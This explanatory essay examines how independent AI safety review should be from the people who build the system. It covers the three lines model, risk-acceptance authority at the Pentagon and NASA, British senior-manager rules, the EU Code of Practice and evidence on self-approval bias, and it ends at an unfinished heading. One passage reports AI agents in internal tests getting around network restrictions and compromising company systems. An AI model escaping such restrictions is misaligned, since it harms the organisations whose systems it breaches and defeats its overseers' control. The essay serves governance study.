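# Independence of safety review in AI development: who may approve what, and how far reviewers should stand from builders as harm and irreversibility grow

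## The people and steps in a safety decision about an AI system

Independence of safety review in AI development is the extent to which the people who judge whether a system is safe enough are separate from the people who build it. The question arises whenever a developer trains a system further, uses it inside the company or releases it to the public. Someone claims that the risks are acceptable, someone should check that claim, and someone decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

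For now, the developer's own staff fill most of these roles. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes companies as both building the systems and making the decisions, while independent evaluators can inspect and warn but have no power to stop anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside verification of developers' safety claims, describes this as companies "grading their own homework" and points to the poor record of this practice in other industries. But a reviewer who stands further from the builders usually knows less about the system and takes longer to reach a view.

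### One release from start to finish

When a company wants to sell access to a new model, the builders, meaning the people who design, train or ship the system, start testing well before launch. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample rulebook for an imaginary developer, gives a fair idea of the schedule. It was written by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Assessment begins with pre-training, the first large stage of training. The developer then runs lighter tests each time the effective computing power behind the model doubles, after each later training phase, and before new teams get access or the model gets new tools. It does a full assessment before release and another whenever the model or its circumstances change materially. METR says it does not believe these rules would reduce risk to an acceptable level.

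The builders compare the test results with thresholds that the company set earlier. Under the hacking threshold in an August 2025 version of METR's draft, a model crosses the threshold when it can solve, half of the time, offensive cybersecurity problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. After that, customers who want to use the model's advanced hacking abilities must first prove their identity.

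The builders use the results to write risk claims. A risk claim is a checkable statement that a given harm is unlikely enough or limited enough under stated conditions. "With its filters on, the model gives an amateur no meaningful help in breaking into a company network" could qualify, because a tester could try to prove it wrong. "The model is safe" does not, because it names neither a harm nor any conditions. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise argue that whoever calls a system safe should also say what would show it to be unsafe.

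A risk reviewer then challenges the claim by checking whether the builders tried hard enough to draw the dangerous ability out of the model, and whether the conditions in the claim match how customers will really use it. The reviewer may find that the evidence supports the claim, only a narrower version of it, or neither. At the same time, a legal reviewer advises whether the release is lawful and what liability it brings, which is a separate matter from whether it is dangerous.

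Some risk remains even with every safeguard in place. A named executive, the accountable owner, decides whether to proceed despite that risk and answers for the result. The formal decision to proceed is called risk acceptance. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, divides this decision into two steps. Companies that sign the Code first determine whether the risk is acceptable by criteria they have written down, then decide on that basis whether to proceed with development, sale or use. A board of directors or an external reviewer, who is employed by another organisation, may then review the decision.

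Writing the criteria down early matters because a company that decides how much risk it will bear only after seeing the test scores can always find a standard that its model meets. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the usual stages of risk management as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and places the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before there are any results.

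A release is only the last of what may be hundreds of decisions. Earlier on, someone chose which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want records of those choices too. Harm can also occur before release. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. No customers were involved. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside checks largely missed the risks from models that companies use internally before release.

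### Checking, advising, approving, accepting

A signature on a release form can record any of four acts. Checking a claim means comparing it with the evidence and reporting the result. Advising means giving an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. Approving means giving consent that the work needs to proceed, so an approver can veto it, unlike a reviewer who may only comment. Accepting a risk means knowing what may still go wrong, choosing to go ahead anyway, and answering for that choice afterwards.

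If an approver writes in a memo, "I have concerns about the hacking tests", the launch therefore has to wait until somebody deals with those concerns. The same memo from an adviser goes on file but doesn't hold up the launch.

Companies are often vague about which of these powers their reviewers have. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria and could not tell from them who holds the final decision or a veto. Companies may have clearer internal rules, but an outsider who reads only the published policy can't know whether a reviewer's objection would be binding.

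Rosenbacke and colleagues propose keeping a written record for each case. It would list who supplied the evidence, who challenged it before the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened in the end. The timing of the challenge matters because if a company logs an objection after the decision, the record shows that a critic spoke but not whether the critic could have changed anything.

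### The three lines model

The best-known scheme for dividing these roles inside one organisation is the three lines model, long standard in banking. *Corporate governance* (2026), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international guidance for banks, defines the first line as the business line, which is responsible for managing the risks it takes, as traders and their managers are for their own trades. The second line consists of the compliance function and the risk management function, which measures and reports risk across the bank independently of the business line. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the whole arrangement works, including the second line, and gives the board its own view.

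The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, revised the model in 2020 and dropped "of defense" from its name because auditors also advise and look ahead. *The Three Lines Model* treats the lines as roles that a company may blend or separate, and no longer as fixed departments. A risk officer who monitors and reports has a role close to an auditor's. When the same officer sets risk limits or writes policy, the IIA counts that work as management, even if the officer reports straight to the board. Auditors have less latitude, because someone else has to audit any management task they take on.

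In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI describes how the three lines of defense model would work in an AI company. The first line is the research and product teams, with responsibility rising from the lead of a single project to the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. The second line is the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, and usually the legal and compliance team. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board's audit committee, whose part-time members otherwise depend on what the executives choose to tell them.

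| Role | What the person does | Place in Schuett's version |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Tests the system and writes the risk claim | First line |
| Accountable owner | Accepts the remaining risk, or refuses it | First line, at executive level |
| Risk reviewer | Checks and challenges the claim | Second line |
| Legal reviewer | Advises on lawfulness and liability | Second line |
| Internal auditor | Examines whether the other roles work | Third line |
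| Board | Oversees the executives | Above the lines |
| External reviewer | Checks from another organisation | Outside the lines |

Schuett places lawyers in the second line when they only advise, but in the first when they are themselves responsible for making the company comply. People who work on safety can also belong to the first line. Schuett's sample organisation chart gives a head of alignment, who leads research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as an example of a research manager, and research is first-line work. The technical safety, ethics and policy teams at AI companies could in principle act as a second line, but Schuett thinks that they rarely see risk management as their job and that companies should probably not assign it to them.

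The EU's *Code of Practice* divides responsibilities in nearly the same way. It distinguishes overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assuring that the management is adequate. In the arrangement the Code presumes to be sufficient, the risk owners are executives who also run the work that creates the risk, such as a head of research. The executive who monitors them must not also run research or product development. Small and medium-sized companies face lighter requirements.

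In a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, cited by Schuett, 88% said their organisations had adopted the model. In 2023 Schuett found no public evidence that the big technology companies or the AI research labs had done so, although the big companies did have internal audit teams. The policies that Stelling and colleagues read two years later showed little progress. The median company scored zero on having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

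### What goes wrong with it

It is hard to say whether AI companies lose much by this, because nobody has shown that the model works. Schuett looked for good studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. A survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited units of the same firm, and found that managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. The sample is small, and managers' impressions are a weak measure of actual risk.

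The failures are better documented. In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) identify four weaknesses in a series of bank scandals. People in the first line earn bonuses based on revenue, so they treat control as secondary. Risk staff formally report to the board but answer to senior management day to day, and over time they may adopt the outlook of the people they monitor. Risk staff also often have less experience and lower pay than the traders. Auditors examine only the areas they themselves judge to be risky.

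In two of the cases, every line of defence was in place and it didn't help. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, held unauthorised positions for more than a year. The back office and the risk control department noticed irregularities and opened several inquiries, but Kerviel gave false answers and no one in the second line challenged them hard enough. At UBS, internal auditors reviewed the desk whose mortgage derivatives nearly caused the bank to collapse. They found weaknesses in its controls but took months to finalise the report.

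Both failures could carry over to AI. Builders generally know their model better than any reviewer does, and Schuett notes that second lines in general may not realise they see only what the first line shows them. On delay, Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a company that audits once a year would release about three models between audits.

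Arndorfer and Minto propose adding a fourth line of external auditors and bank supervisors. Critics reply that more layers slow the work, cost money and can create a false sense of security. Schuett quotes one such complaint: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The expense and delay also depend on what the auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues judge that auditing the model itself gives the most direct evidence of danger, but is expensive, goes out of date quickly and delays releases. Auditing who may decide what is cheap and causes little delay, but gives only indirect evidence of danger.

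### Three decisions to compare

How much of this machinery a decision deserves depends on the decision, and three examples will serve for comparison.

A company wants its customer-service chatbot to greet people less stiffly, so it rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything. If customers dislike the change, an employee can restore the old prompt in minutes.

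Another company launches an agent, an AI system that acts on its own, to book travel and pay invoices with customers' money. The company can switch the agent off when something goes wrong, but by then the agent may have made payments, some of which can't be recovered.

A third company can offer its powerful model in two ways. It can run the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access, or it can publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the copies.

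Few people would hire an outside auditor to approve a greeting. For the agent and the weights, it is much less clear whether a colleague can do the review or whether the reviewer should come from another department or organisation. It is also less clear when the protection of a more distant reviewer is worth the delay, the expense and the lost familiarity with the system. The answers depend heavily on irreversibility, the extent to which nobody can undo a decision or its harm after finding the fault. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision is real only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

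## Who owns a risk claim and who may accept the risk

When people at an AI company say somebody "owns" the risk of a release, they may mean the person who produced the evidence, the person who judged it good enough, or the person who decided to go ahead. In an orderly release, these are a builder, a risk reviewer and the accountable owner.

Suppose a test engineer reports that an agent refused 98% of the forged invoices in a test. The engineer is responsible for the accuracy of that number. The reviewer is responsible for judging whether 98% is enough, which depends on how many forged invoices will arrive and what each one costs. An executive may then launch and accept the losses or wait for a better model, and either choice is consistent with the test and the review. If a company doesn't separate these three responsibilities, a good test score can lead to a launch that nobody decided on.

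### Splitting one claim into parts

"The agent is safe to release" is too broad for anyone to own. Take the agent that books travel and pays invoices. One team knows about its spending limits, another about its resistance to fraud, and another about how fast the company can switch it off. The company could replace the broad claim with five narrower ones, as in this example with invented figures:

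| Claim | Owner of the evidence | Reviewer | Conditions | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot pay more than $500 unless the customer confirms | Payments engineer | Security engineer from another team | All payments go through the company's own payment service | When the payment code changes |
| The agent pays fewer than 1 in 50 forged invoices | Evaluation lead | Fraud analyst in the risk department | Invoices in English | After three months or a model update |
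| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks hidden in web pages make the agent pay a stranger | Model security lead | Tester who did not build the defences | The agent has no tools except its browser and the payment service | After one month or a new tool |
| Staff can stop every running agent within five minutes | Operations lead | Reliability engineer from another department | All agents run on the company's servers | After three months without a drill |
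| The company can refund all wrong payments within ten days | Finance lead | Risk analyst | Total losses stay under $2 million | When the number of customers doubles |

One executive, who is not among these ten people, owns the launch. The conditions limit each claim to cases that someone has tested. If the sales team wants customers who receive invoices in Polish, the forgery claim doesn't cover them, so its owner has to run new tests. The claim about hidden attacks expires soonest because attackers learn. The spending limit is ordinary code and holds until someone changes it.

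NASA has a milder version of the expiry date. For every risk that a manager accepts, its *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) requires a record of the assumptions behind the decision and how often someone will recheck them. The acceptance stands between checks, whereas an expiry date ends the permission that rested on a claim unless somebody renews it.

Splitting a claim makes it easier to check, but also easier to overlook the overall risk. If each of the five claims has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 10%. NASA's managers therefore have to track the combined effect of the risks they accept. For a crewed vehicle, the decision-maker may need the total probability of losing the crew as well as a list of separate dangers.

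There will also be harms that none of the five claims covers, such as an agent booking the wrong flight for someone travelling for surgery. Someone therefore has to own a sixth claim, that the first five cover every serious harm, and a reviewer has to test it by looking for serious harms they leave out.

A company can also accept a risk without noticing. NASA counts relaxing a safety requirement or cutting back on promised tests as a decision to accept risk, and asks for the same justification and signatures as for any other such decision. Under that rule, an AI company that skips its monthly attack test to meet a launch date has accepted a risk, and someone with the authority to accept it must sign.

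### The Pentagon's ladder

The worse a risk is, the more senior the person who accepts it should be. The US Department of Defense sets out levels of authority for this in its standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). Engineers list a system's hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident, and rate each one by how severe the accident would be and how likely it is. A hazard belongs in a severity category if it could cause any one of the harms listed for that category.

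| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one day of work | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
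| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no day of work | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Severity and probability together give one of four risk levels:

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (likely to occur often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (will occur several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
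| Occasional (likely to occur at some time) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (unlikely but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (generally under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, Eliminated, is for hazards that engineers have removed. Training, warnings and protective equipment never justify that rating, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards. An AI company's terms of use, which tell customers not to misuse a model, are this kind of weak measure.

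The standard refers to a separate Pentagon instruction for who may accept each level of risk. A program manager, who runs the project, accepts Low and Medium risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of projects, accepts Serious risks. Only the component acquisition executive, who oversees equipment purchases for a whole service such as the Army, accepts High risks.

For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree. When equipment enters service, this is the command or agency the military has designated to represent them. In a test, it is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed. The representative must be equivalent in rank to the official accepting the risk, presumably because a junior officer would find it hard to refuse a general.

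The official has to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. If accident reports or experience with similar systems later show that the risk is higher or lower than people thought, an official has to accept the revised risk too.

Suppose an AI company copied the ladder for its invoice agent. A flaw that could cost customers $3 million is Critical. If the accident is likely to happen at some time, the risk is Serious, and an executive above the project has to accept it with the customers' representative concurring. If the builders add a safeguard and now rate the accident Remote, the risk drops to Medium, so the project's own manager can accept it and the customers' representative no longer has to concur.

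So whoever estimates the probability also determines who may accept the risk. This is tolerable for a vehicle part with a long record of failures, but more worrying for a new AI model, where the estimate may rest on a few weeks of tests. The problem is most serious for the worst harms, because a Catastrophic accident that the builders rate as Improbable is only a Medium risk. A company that used the table unchanged could let a project manager publish a model's weights because the team itself estimated that deadly misuse was very unlikely. The standard lets military departments approve tailored tables, and an AI company would need one. It would also need to make a reviewer responsible for the finding on probability.

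The severity scale also stops too early for AI. One death and a million deaths both count as Catastrophic, so the larger disaster doesn't require a more senior official to accept the risk.

Another limitation is that the standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further safeguards. This establishes who decides but doesn't limit how much risk that person may accept. AI companies' safety policies have the same gap. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

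### One name on the decision

NASA requires a single manager, not a committee, to make each decision to accept a risk. The manager signs a form that sets out the technical case, the assumptions and the reasons for accepting the risk. A manager who delegates parts of the work remains accountable for the decision.

At NASA, too, the decision moves up as the risk grows, at thresholds that each unit agrees with the level above it. In one example, a team is building a science module with a target mass of 50 kg. The team can manage the risk of exceeding the target itself until the probability passes an agreed figure, and then its superiors take over. NASA's reason is that a higher-level manager has more authority and flexibility, and may be able to fix a problem that the team could only accept.

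A single owner also needs power over the things that determine the result. The US Air Force has been renaming its program executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives" and giving them more authority. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said in November 2025 that each would be "the single accountable official" (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). By July 2026 the Air Force had these executives for all 17 portfolios. In *How the Air Force is revamping its acquisition shop with new 'portfolios'* (Breaking Defense, 2026), an Air Force spokesperson said that these leaders answer for outcomes without controlling staffing, contracting or airworthiness, and that the service wanted to move such powers to or close to them.

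The complaint is fair for staffing and contracts, since nobody should answer for a late aircraft if another office refused to hire the engineers. Airworthiness is different because it is a finding about whether the aircraft is safe to fly. An executive who controls that finding and also answers for fast delivery has a reason to declare the aircraft safe. In January 2026 the Air Force was still working out which powers to hand over. An AI company could give its accountable owner full control over budget, staff and launch date, and still have someone else make the finding on each risk claim.

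### Named managers in British banks

British law goes further and makes named individuals in finance answerable to a regulator. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime dates from 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a firm must get regulators' approval before appointing anyone to a senior management function. The regulators check that the person is fit for the job, and the firm must make clear what the person is responsible for.

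If something goes wrong, the regulators know whom to question. They can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or end a breach of the rules, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. So managers aren't held responsible for every bad result. A manager who commissioned a competent review and acted on it would have a much better defence than one who never sought a review. This gives executives a personal reason to want reviewers who find problems, though it may also tempt them to collect favourable reports as protection.

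The government and the regulators want to halve the burden the regime puts on firms. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes proposals under which regulators would still approve some senior managers in advance, but firms would assess candidates for other senior posts themselves and notify the regulators. Managers in both groups would have the same duties. Since April 2026, Financial Conduct Authority rules (FCA, 2026) have given firms 12 weeks to apply for approval of someone who has stepped into a senior role. Previously, firms had to obtain the approval within that time.

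Most respondents to the government's consultation favoured letting regulators cut the number of senior roles. Some warned that too few roles would leave gaps in accountability or give the people in the remaining roles too much responsibility. The same warning applies to an AI company that makes its chief executive the accountable owner of every release, because no chief executive can study hundreds of decisions.

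The regime covers financial firms, so it reaches AI mainly when a bank or an insurer uses it. The FCA doesn't plan special rules for AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that in January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised this approach and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers should have about their firms' AI. Without that guidance, a manager can't easily know which steps a regulator would consider reasonable for a system whose behaviour even its builders can't fully predict.

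### What the EU Code asks for

For developers of the most advanced models, the nearest equivalent is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice. Each company that signs the Code must write a safety framework that describes how the company allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from such models. The company must settle the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, so the allocation should be in writing before anyone has to defend a launch.

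METR's sample framework pairs this allocation with commitments on resources, a healthy risk culture and readiness for serious incidents. Resources matter because a head of risk without staff or computing power can't check much.

Under the Code, a company defines tiers for each systemic risk and lists the safeguards that each tier requires. A higher tier therefore brings stronger safeguards, but the Code, unlike the Pentagon, has no table that assigns the decision to a more senior person. The two approaches would fit together well, since a company could follow the Code in setting a limit for each tier and also write down who may accept the remaining risk.

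### Do more signatures leave nobody responsible?

When owners, reviewers and users' representatives all sign, each may rely on the others. Schuett's critic had the same worry, and a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané gives it some support. Students joined a discussion over an intercom, during which one speaker, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed that they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

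If five people each act 31% of the time, independently of one another, at least one will call for help about 84% of the time. So five listeners gave the victim no better chance than one. If reviewers behaved like this, a company would gain nothing by requiring five signatures on a release form instead of one.

But nobody in that experiment had been made responsible for acting. In 1975 Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a radio on a beach. Only 20% of nearby sunbathers tried to stop the thief, but 95% did when the radio's owner had asked them to watch it. Making one person responsible seems to undo much of the effect. Both experiments involved strangers with no bonus or career at stake, so they are only a rough guide to how staff will behave at an AI company.

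Under the British regime, firms must certify every year that certain staff below the senior managers are fit for their roles. Firms with many such staff told the government that they had to carry out thousands of assessments, and several respondents said that the certificate had become a formality. Many of them were regulated firms with an interest in lighter rules, and a small minority of respondents thought that certification strengthened accountability. The government now intends to remove the certification requirement from the statute but keep the named senior managers.

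Defenders of separate review reply that reviewers are responsible for their findings, never for the decision. On this view, the number of people who sign matters little as long as each signs off on a different question. If the agent pays many forged invoices, the fraud analyst is accountable for having passed a poor test. The executive is accountable for the launch and can't defend it by saying the reviewers approved it, because the reviewers judged only whether the evidence supported the claims.

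This works in theory, but a reviewer with no say in the decision is easy to ignore. NASA gives its reviewers more say. Its technical authorities, who are specialists in safety, engineering and health, judge whether the case is sound, whether the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and whether the risk is acceptable. The last judgment is close to an opinion on the decision itself. If they disagree with the manager, the decision moves up one level. If they agree, the manager still has to report the accepted risk to that level. An objection therefore changes who decides, but one person still makes the decision. That looks like the better rule for AI companies, because an executive who wants to overrule a reviewer has to persuade a superior first.

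### Consent when the public bears the risk

The person who accepts a risk is often not the person it would hurt. When a decision endangers people, NASA requires the consent of those who would take the risk, such as astronauts or pilots. Their official spokespersons and their chain of supervisors formally give this consent on their behalf. This is a reasonable substitute for personal consent because astronauts are volunteers who understand the danger and have colleagues to speak for them.

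NASA's Administrator, the head of the agency, consents on the general public's behalf to any risk to safety or property. The people under a rocket's path don't take part in the decision. The Administrator also sets how much risk NASA will take in human spaceflight, and so represents both the agency that wants to fly and the people the flight endangers. But the President appoints the Administrator and the Senate confirms the choice, which gives citizens indirect influence over the decision. An AI company's chief executive, who answers to a board and investors, has no comparable claim to consent for the public.

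Customers of the invoice agent can give real consent if the company tells them what losses to expect and lets them set a spending limit. The suppliers whom the agent fails to pay have not agreed to the risk. If the company publishes a model's weights, the people at risk may never have heard of the company, and they cannot opt out later.

A company could adapt the Pentagon's practice of having a users' representative by giving someone outside the business the power to refuse risks, but only the largest ones. The EU Code requires much less. A company that signs it must describe whether input from governments and other outsiders influences its decision to proceed and, if it does, by what process, but the company could comply by writing that they have no influence.

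Giving a representative a veto would also have problems. Members of the public disagree about how much risk to bear, and many would lose from a refusal, such as patients waiting for a treatment the model might help find. No one can consent for all of them as an astronaut can consent to their own risk. At most, they would get a decision by someone who knows the risk, gains nothing from the launch, and can lose the post if the public objects.

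## Self-approval: what it is and why it fails

Self-approval is approval of a risk claim by someone who made it or who depends on those who made it. Sometimes this is obvious, as when the team that built the invoice agent's fraud filter also signs the statement that the filter works. More often, a second person also signs but isn't in a position to refuse. Both forms arise easily when a company wants to launch a product, because most people there gain from the launch and the person who built the product is often the quickest to ask for approval.

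A subordinate may be checking the boss's claim. For example, an evaluation lead says that the agent pays fewer than 1 in 50 forged invoices, and the claim is confirmed by a junior tester whose promotion the lead decides. The approver may also be a manager who had no part in writing the claim but will lose a bonus if the launch is delayed. An executive who runs both research and safety has a similar conflict of interest.

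A reviewer from another department, with no bonus at stake, can still repeat the builders' opinion if the builders choose the evidence. If they run six fraud tests and send over only the four that the agent passed, the reviewer can honestly report that the evidence supports the builders' claim.

Self-approval is hardest to notice when the builder fills in the form that decides whether a review happens. Suppose an engineer has to state on the form whether a new feature lets an agent do anything new with customers' money. The engineer answers no, because the agent could already pay invoices and now just pays them without asking. No reviewer hears of the feature, and there is no bad approval on file for an auditor to find later.

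Self-approval can even have a regulator's blessing, as when the US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees certify parts of Boeing's own aircraft.

### The argument against it

The usual argument against self-approval runs as follows:

1. Builders gain when someone approves their claim.
2. A stake in the answer biases people's judgement, even if they are honest.
3. A separate reviewer has less of a stake.
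4. So a separate reviewer gives a more accurate verdict.

Builders gain from approval, but they also lose if the product fails. Many own shares in the company, and an engineer who has spent years on a model may dread a disaster more than a hired auditor would. But the builder's losses are smaller than everyone else's, and they come later than the gains. Suppose a launch is worth $20,000 to a manager and has a 1% chance of a failure that would cost the manager $500,000 in lost earnings and customers $50 million. The manager's expected loss is only $5,000, so the manager still gains by launching, even though the customers' expected loss is $500,000.

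### Bias in honest people

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a view it calls moral seduction theory. Many professionals believe instead that they can set their interests aside. If the theory is right, hiring people of good character won't solve the problem, and threatening them with punishment won't do much either, because people can't correct a bias they haven't noticed.

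Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested the idea in three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010). In one, 139 auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms in the US read five cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others.

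The gap is modest, and when the auditors worked out the correct figures themselves, the two groups didn't differ significantly. But the auditors had no real client and no money at stake. They also had reason to be on guard, because the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

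In another experiment, 112 members of the public took part in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each side. After advising on the price of a fictional company, the agents privately told the experimenter what they thought it was worth. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the panel's figure.

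Whether agents got a flat fee, a commission, or the hope of future business from their client made no significant difference to these private estimates. With only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But in the remaining experiment every agent got a flat fee, and the two sides still disagreed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Letting agents chat with their clients beforehand didn't significantly change the bias either.

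Working for one side biased people in these experiments whether or not they gained by it, so the premise probably needs rewording. An AI company that takes away a reviewer's launch bonus may achieve little if the reviewer still belongs to the product team and thinks of the launch as "ours".

The experiments were quite different from AI safety review. Most of the participants were young amateurs who spent a short time on an invented company, whereas a professional reviewer has training and written standards. An important similarity, though, is that the rules in the auditors' cases left room for judgement, as they do in AI safety reviews. Reviewers must judge, for example, whether testers tried hard enough to get a dangerous answer out of a model.

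### Paying the inspector

A reviewer from another organisation has no less of a stake than an employee if the builder chooses the reviewer, pays the fee and can hire somebody else next year.

The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, could strike off those who filed false reports, and barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

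*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change the audit system for a random half of 473 plants. For two years, they assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, a process called backchecks. The auditors' fee was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year and depended on accuracy in the second. The auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks then earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

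The remaining plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a common air pollutant, the auditors had put 7% of plants over the legal limit. The engineers found that 59% were over it. The auditors' figures tended to fall between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean:

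| Share of particulate readings just under the limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings from auditors the plants hired were false passes. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, though the assigned auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit.

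In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it reported more violations at the plants that hadn't hired it, so the result isn't explained by better auditors signing up for the new system.

The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished hardest. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants. More truthful audits might not have reduced pollution in a place where nobody acted on them.

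The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Assigned auditors reported sharply higher pollution when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the money helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. With backchecks alone, for example, an auditor who wants to be rehired still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

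For AI, the trial is a warning about outside testers whom the developer picks and pays. It compared two ways of employing outsiders and never tested the plants' own staff, so it doesn't show that outsiders judge better than insiders. Its method is also harder to apply to AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but two good teams may disagree about whether a model can break into a network, because the result depends on how hard and how skilfully each team tries.

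Some evidence on separation inside one organisation comes from a 2011 study of a credit rating agency by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues. A business-oriented ratings team and an internal surveillance team both judged complex bundles of debt. The surveillance team was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This arrangement is closer to a risk department at an AI company, but the study covers only one agency, and the surveillance team may simply have had better analysts.

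Separate reviewers have interests too. Even in a separate department, a reviewer who is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for good launches has a reason to refuse too often. A company can reduce this problem by judging reviewers on how accurate their findings turn out to be, and by leaving the decision to an accountable owner who also bears the consequences of delay.

### Builders know the system best

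Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an unbiased reviewer who understands little can do worse than a biased expert.

Separating reviewers from builders improves the verdict only when the gain in candour outweighs the loss of knowledge. Suppose, using invented figures, that builders would notice 90% of a system's serious faults but, with a launch approaching, would report only half of those as serious. The company would then hear about 45% of the faults. A separate reviewer who noticed 60% and reported 95% of those would tell the company about 57%. But if the builders reported 70% of what they noticed, the company would hear about 63% and would do better to rely on them. The real figures for AI would be hard to find.

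In Gujarat, the same audit firms, with the same skills, reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, so lack of knowledge wasn't the obstacle. But measuring pollution is a standard procedure, and testing a new AI model often isn't, so the objection is stronger for AI than it was for the factories.

The usual proposal is for the builders to run tests, explain the design and point out its weak spots, while someone else gives the verdict. This is sensible, but the reviewer still learns about the system mainly from the builders, who can select which evidence to show. So the reviewer needs a list of every test the builders ran, including those they abandoned, and enough access and skill to run some tests independently.

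The most practical argument for self-approval is that a company that changes its products constantly can't send every change to a committee. Most changes, such as giving a chatbot a friendlier greeting, are harmless, but someone still has to decide which ones are.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

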